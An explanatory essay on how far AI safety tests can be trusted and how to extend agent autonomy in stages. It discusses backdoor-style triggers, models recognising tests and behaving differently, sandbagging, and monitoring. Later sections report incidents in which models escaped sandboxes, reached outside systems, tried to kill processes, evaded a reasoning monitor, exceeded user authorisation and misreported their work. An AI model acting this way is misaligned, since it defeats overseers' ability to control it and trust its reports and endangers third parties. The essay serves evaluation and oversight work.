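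Suppose that one test drive in 10,000 has snow, half of the owner's drives do, and an unsafe car always fails in snow. There is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 random test drives has snow, so a safe car and an unsafe one will usually have identical test records. But the unsafe car will fail on half of the owner's drives and the safe one on none. By the formula, any estimate, whatever the statistical method, will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two cars.

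If one test in 1,000 includes a trigger, testers need 1,000 tests on average to encounter the first and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. If they know that snow may be a problem and hold 5% of the drives in snow, 60 drives are enough for the same chance. Test plans therefore need to cover rare but severe cases separately, and testers must reweight those results before combining them with the rest.

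Choosing tests deliberately works less well if nobody knows what the trigger might be. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, these testers are no more likely to find one than if they guessed. But the guaranteed error is then tiny, because such triggers are on average as rare in use as in the tests. To get triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find, he has to assume that somebody with a secret key produces them and that a standard but unproven assumption of cryptography holds.

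These results concern the worst possible model. They do not show that any real model has such triggers, or how likely one is to have them. The first result uses a standard argument that other researchers can easily check. The paper also claims that examining a model's internal workings can get around the limits, but this claim deserves more caution because its proof still contains abandoned attempts and corrections. The claim also assumes access to samples from real use, which a tester may not have before release.

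### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The trigger could also be real use itself. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in the two, the trigger is always present in real use but never in tests, so running more tests of the same kind would not help.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests without writing insecure code. Suppose the assistant was equally likely beforehand to be sound or misaligned, and that a misaligned one writes insecure code 1% of the time. A misaligned assistant would have a 0.99^1000 chance of passing every test, or about 1 in 23,000, so the result seems to be overwhelming evidence that the assistant is sound.

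A misaligned assistant that always recognises tests and behaves well in them passes every time, as a sound one does. If the chance of misalignment was 50% before testing, by Bayes' rule it is still 50% after the assistant passes. Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant recognises 99% of the tests and writes insecure code in 1% of the others. It would still pass all 1,000 about 90% of the time, so passing them all lowers the chance of misalignment only to 47.5%.

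An AI system does not need to be conscious or have desires to behave differently when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust. The carmakers programmed that deliberately, but a model might acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it.

Current models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were usually obvious, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test cases, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of cases in real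 use.

Replayed conversations came much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the researchers' measures of evaluation awareness. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model has to continue from an older model's replies, and the mismatch might make the test easier to recognise.

Other evidence suggests the problem is growing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by over 100 experts, that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a training experiment in which his team first removed the examples where the model showed awareness of being tested. The awareness still increased during training, and he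 expects the same at every company that trains models this way.

More realistic tests can reduce evaluation awareness. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in its automated alignment tests, filtered out unrealistic ones, and found that both changes lowered awareness in runs on ten models. But researchers usually measure awareness from what a model writes, so a model may still recognize a test without showing it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys remedies of this kind and argues that without them, test results don't support valid conclusions about real use.

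Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, models became more honest and less deceptive on average when researchers rewrote the prompts to look like real use. Some models may treat an artificial scenario as a game in which deception is part of the role. A poor result in an unrealistic test can therefore be as misleading as a good one, and assessors should not assume that the error always favours the developer.

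### Safe tests and real power

Making tests more realistic eventually conflicts with keeping them safe. A safe test has to limit what the model can do, or it could cause the harm that the testers want to prevent. Williams and colleagues give this reason for not letting an unreleased model act on live systems. Such limits had already failed in cybersecurity exercises, where Claude models reached real companies' systems. But a useful deployment has to give the model some real power, for example over files, money or other people's computers. The test therefore always differs from the deployment in how much harm the model can do, and a sufficiently capable model might notice the difference.

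*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* explains that researchers would have to give a model real power to observe directly how it behaves with it, but they should not do so until they have evidence that it is safe. They could instead compare two artificial settings, one labelled as a test and the other as real use. Both settings would have to be safe, however, so the comparison would leave out the most important difference, which is whether the model has real power.

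Despite this argument, safe tests can still find many failures, since plain mistakes are common and a model will make them whether or not anything is at stake. A developer can also increase a model's power in stages and watch what happens at each one. The hardest case is a model that would deliberately behave well until it had enough power to do serious harm.

One reply is to estimate an upper limit on how well a model could tell the difference. The same post proposes that human experts, aided by AI tools, try to distinguish test environments from ones with real access. The experts can safely explore an environment with real access because the researchers already trust them. Researchers would also train a classifier on records of these attempts, since language models can pick up details in text that people miss. If neither the experts nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a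 model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

Its authors think the main gap is that a model might use its skill with text to decide what to examine, whereas the experts' classifier would only analyse what people had already collected. The exercise would also be expensive, they do not expect it to work for systems far more capable than people, and even a good result would not rule out every form of deception. A commenter adds that a widely used model may encounter a billion situations, some of which will look more real than anything in a much smaller set of tests, so a limit on how well it can tell tests from real use in typical cases does not apply to the most extreme case.

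Another reply is to test what a model can do instead of how it chooses to behave. If it lacks the skills to cause serious harm, or to hide harmful actions from the people checking its work, it matters less whether it can recognise a test. But a low score is evidence of inability only if the model did its best, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that fails a test of one route to harm might still succeed by another that nobody thought to test. As models improve, they will also pass more of these tests, and developers will then need evidence about how the models behave when they have real power, which a safe test cannot fully provide.

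## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

An AI system's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving or watching each action. Extending autonomy usually changes several things at once. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of tasks in a supervised test and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so 0.1% of tasks end in harm. The company then lets the agent work alone on a wider mix of tasks, where it makes errors on 3%. With no reviewer, every error causes harm, so the harm rate is 3%, or 30 times the rate in the test.

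The wider mix of tasks triples the harm, and removing the reviewer multiplies it by another ten. Each error may also do more damage. An agent that can make payments can do more harm with one mistake than an agent that drafts letters, and without a reviewer, a mistake may go unnoticed until the agent has built further work on it. If each error did twice as much damage, the total harm would be 60 times as high. The company could have predicted the factor of ten if it had kept a record of the reviewer's corrections, but it could not have predicted the factor of three without testing the new tasks.

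### How much a clean record proves

Developers often point to a record with no failures. The rule of three is a quick way to judge such a record. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of a clean record. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate.

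After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a month could still fail 100 times a month. The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If 2,970 of the trials were routine and 30 were hard, the bound for hard tasks alone is about 10%. In a job where 40% of the tasks are hard, the overall failure rate could be almost 4%. A single failure in testing also raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need over 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to get it back to 0.1%.

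When a harm is very rare, showing that a system is safe enough can take an impractical number of trials. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

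The number of miles needed depends on the type of harm and how much confidence people demand. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so about four million miles without one would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers. But Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe enough before they go on sale. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, but mostly while running a taxi service, so that evidence could not have informed the decision to start the service.

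### Runs that fail together

The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeated runs of one model may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean trials consisted of 100 tasks with 30 runs each. If the model does the same thing every time it sees a given task, the developer has really run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Most models vary somewhat between runs, so the truth is usually in between. A common approximation is:

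effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 30 runs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 440 independent runs, and the bound is 0.7%.

Using 3,000 different tasks would solve this problem, but all 3,000 runs would still depend on the same training. If the model mishandles a situation once, it will probably do so again, whereas a weakness in one of 3,000 human drivers is little evidence about the others, because they have different habits and experience. The model's failures in real use can therefore come in clusters. An agent might process invoices correctly for months and then make hundreds of errors in a day because a supplier has changed its form.

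The rule also assumes that nothing changes. Lorenzo Strigini pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that the argument in *Driving to Safety* holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strictly speaking, every update to a model restarts the count, though the old results are still useful evidence if the update is small.

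This would be a bigger problem for a model that kept learning from its users. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from complaints about its refusals and gradually refuses less. After six months, without any attack or new release, its safety test results no longer describe how it behaves. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed, and automatically retesting it if it exceeds that limit. It notes that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale.

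### Good records, safety cases and the cost of delay

Many organisations give a system more autonomy because it has done well so far, as they would with a new employee. This is a reasonable approach because real work is better evidence about the target conditions than an artificial test, and the record takes no extra effort to collect. It works well when the new permission changes little, failures are common enough to have shown up already, and the organisation can easily repair any damage. It works badly when a supervisor produced part of the good record, or when the new tasks differ from the old ones.

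A stricter approach is to require a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough before they develop or deploy it, and it counts applying a system to particular real-world tasks as deployment. An agent that is safe enough to draft refunds would then need a new argument before it could pay them. The argument can use evidence other than trials, such as proof that the agent has no access to the main bank account. A crash record, in contrast, can only come after a car is on the road, and Waymo keeps its safety case separate from it.

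Many safety cases for AI are weak because they rely on tests in which the system failed to do something dangerous. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that such tests can show what a system can do but not what it cannot do. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The rule of three does not solve this problem, because its upper bound on the rate of dangerous behavior applies only to the tested conditions.

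Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for autonomous systems than for misuse by people. To assess misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. But a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had elicited. A safety case based on limits on what the system can access is therefore usually stronger than one based on what it is unable to do, provided somebody has checked that the limits work.

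Waiting for better evidence can also cost lives, if the system is already safer than whatever people use in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of this trade-off by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and are about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000. The researchers examined 500 scenarios, and in none of them did waiting save more lives in the long run. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company that was developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

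The model assumes that self-driving cars improve faster when they drive more, and that the public doesn't turn against them. Kalra warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. She thinks the best policy is probably somewhere between releasing cars that are barely better than the average driver and waiting until they are nearly perfect.

A more serious problem is that nobody could have confirmed that the first cars were 10% safer. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, a fleet with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show it, which would take the hundred test cars a thousand years. Showing a 10% lower injury rate would still take about 320 million miles. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. The argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it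 does not justify releasing a system when nobody knows whether it is safer than the alternative.

The same comparison matters for AI agents. Suppose staff working without AI would make harmful errors on 4% of the wider mix of tasks in the opening example. An unsupervised agent with a 3% error rate would then prevent 10 harms per 1,000 tasks, so delaying its use would do real damage. If the staff rate were only 1%, the agent would cause 20 extra harms per 1,000 tasks. But the company could also use the agent and keep the reviewer. If the reviewer still caught 90% of the errors, only 0.3% of tasks would end in harm. The main drawback of delaying autonomy would then be the time spent on review, unless there were too few reviewers to handle all the work.

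### A procedure for extending autonomy

An organisation can take all three arguments into account in one decision. Suppose an online shop has an agent that proposes refunds of up to $50. In a trial, staff checked 3,000 proposals and corrected 30 of them. The shop now wants the agent to pay refunds without approval.

1. Write down the conditions that the evidence covers. These include the version of the model, its tools, the kinds of task, the users and what the supervisors did. The shop's evidence covers one version of the agent, customers who write in English, and a person who checked every refund.
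2. List everything the new permission would change. It removes the person who checks, but it may also change the customers, because some people will send false claims if they learn that the shop pays automatically.
3. Estimate the harm under the new conditions, or at least find an upper limit. Staff corrected 1% of proposals, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.4%. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month, that could mean 140 wrong payments, worth at most $7,000. False claims could raise this, and staff may have missed some errors. But because of the $50 limit, the shop can't lose more than $500,000 a month even if every payment is wrong, and it can reduce this by allowing fewer automatic payments at first.
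4. Widen one condition at a time. If the shop removed approval, raised the limit to $500 and added customers in three other languages all in the same week, it would not know which change had caused any new errors.
5. Keep checking a random sample. The shop could have staff check 5% of the automatic refunds, or 500 a month. The sample has to be random, as with audits of blocked actions.
6. Decide beforehand what would reverse the step, and who will reverse it. The shop might restore approval if the monthly sample contains 11 or more errors. If the error rate is still 1%, this will happen by chance about once in 75 months. If the rate has tripled, the shop has an almost 90% chance of finding out in the first month. One very serious error should also be enough to restore approval, and a new version of the model should send the shop back to the first step.

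The order of the changes also matters. In the opening example, the company could have widened the mix of tasks while the reviewer was still there, and removed the reviewer only after seeing the results.

| Stage | Tasks with errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Tasks that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Wider mix, with reviewer | 3% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Wider mix, without reviewer | 3% | None | 3% |

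At the second stage, the reviewer would have corrected about 27 tasks in every 1,000 instead of 9. The company would have discovered the higher error rate while the errors were causing a tenth as much harm.

Audits and reversal rules are useful only when the organisation can survive the first few failures. If an agent could delete the only copy of a database, checking a sample of its actions afterwards would come too late. Before granting that kind of permission, the organisation needs a safety case or a technical limit, such as a backup that the agent can't reach.

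### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision that followed much of this procedure. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and gave some staff access to it under monitoring. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal message system, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub.

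OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not detected this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Because a series of steps can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

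OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The decision had strengths. OpenAI withdrew the permission when the model misbehaved, changed the safeguards before restoring it, and gave access only to a limited group. But the post does not give the number of replays or later sessions, so readers can't apply the rule of three. Even 300 independent sessions without a serious incident would leave open a rate as high as 1%, and that limit would cover only incidents that somebody noticed. The replays also covered only known failures. OpenAI acknowledges that the model does not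 always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so an uneventful replay doesn't necessarily show that the safeguards worked.

The severity ratings also call for some caution. In one supposedly minor case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this case by what happened, luck made the safeguards look better. A rating based on what the command could have done would be more useful for deciding whether to extend access. The evidence supports limited use by staff with the monitor on, which is what OpenAI allowed, but not use by the public or without the monitor.

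### When the test environment was not sealed

The procedure begins with a list of conditions, and the list can be wrong. Anthropic's was wrong in the cybersecurity exercises it disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models reached real companies' systems. A developer can reasonably let a model practise attacks in a sealed environment, because a successful attack harms nobody as long as the environment really is sealed. Anthropic had in effect unknowingly given the models an extra permission, and nobody had assessed the harm they could do with it.

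A developer therefore needs to test the containment separately before using it as a reason to allow dangerous behaviour. The developer also needs a monitor that would notice an escape and a way to stop the exercise immediately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into outside platforms.

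After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It resumed smaller work first, under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August, once its new safety requirements were in place. This staged extension did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. The monitoring worked, but the delay is a good argument for deciding in advance which alerts should stop a run automatically.

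Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders can't check that condition, because it depends on the company's confidence. OpenAI later described more specific steps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company cut off internet access for training, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. As long as the block holds, removing internet access limits what a model can do whether or not it is well behaved, so it is a better safeguard than another round of training.

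On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The finding makes the long-running model's good record somewhat less convincing, because a monitor with a similar gap could have missed a serious incident.

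OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the July attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An assessor who counted only the incidents known in July would have greatly underestimated the problem. Before relying on a clean record, an organisation should find out how thoroughly anyone has looked for incidents.

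### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex work with little human help that it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did so without asking. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had improved in other ways, and Mint describes a trade-off between making it persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its limits.

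Inaccurate reports matter especially for a decision about autonomy because users rely on them to supervise the model. If misleading reports reduced the share of errors that a reviewer catches from 90% to 50%, the harm would be five times as high even if the model made no more errors. Holding the model back was therefore reasonable, and it shows that OpenAI was willing to let a test result delay a product.

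However, comparing a model with its predecessor is not enough to decide how much autonomy to give it. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both could be correct, because a model can improve in the situations its developer tests and get worse in others. A successor that is no worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests could still be unsafe for some kinds of work.

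OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Before expanding its internal use, the company tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also made the public version refuse more cybersecurity requests, even though this blocks some legitimate work. These steps fit the procedure well because they limit what the model can do and let OpenAI reverse course quickly.

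In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests tend to become more misleading as models improve. That may be too strong as a general rule, but a model that recognises tests more often needs better scores to provide equally strong evidence of alignment.

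The omissions resemble one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. They may be milder, since failing to mention an obstacle is usually less serious than giving a false account of what the model did. OpenAI has said it is investigating the cause. But it released the model on the same day to many kinds of paying users, whose tasks and supervision habits differ from those of OpenAI's staff. The company can forecast some effects by replaying old conversations, but not how carefully people will check the model's work on new tasks. The release would be easier to judge if OpenAI had announced beforehand how often the model could leave out an obstacle before the company would restrict or withdraw it.
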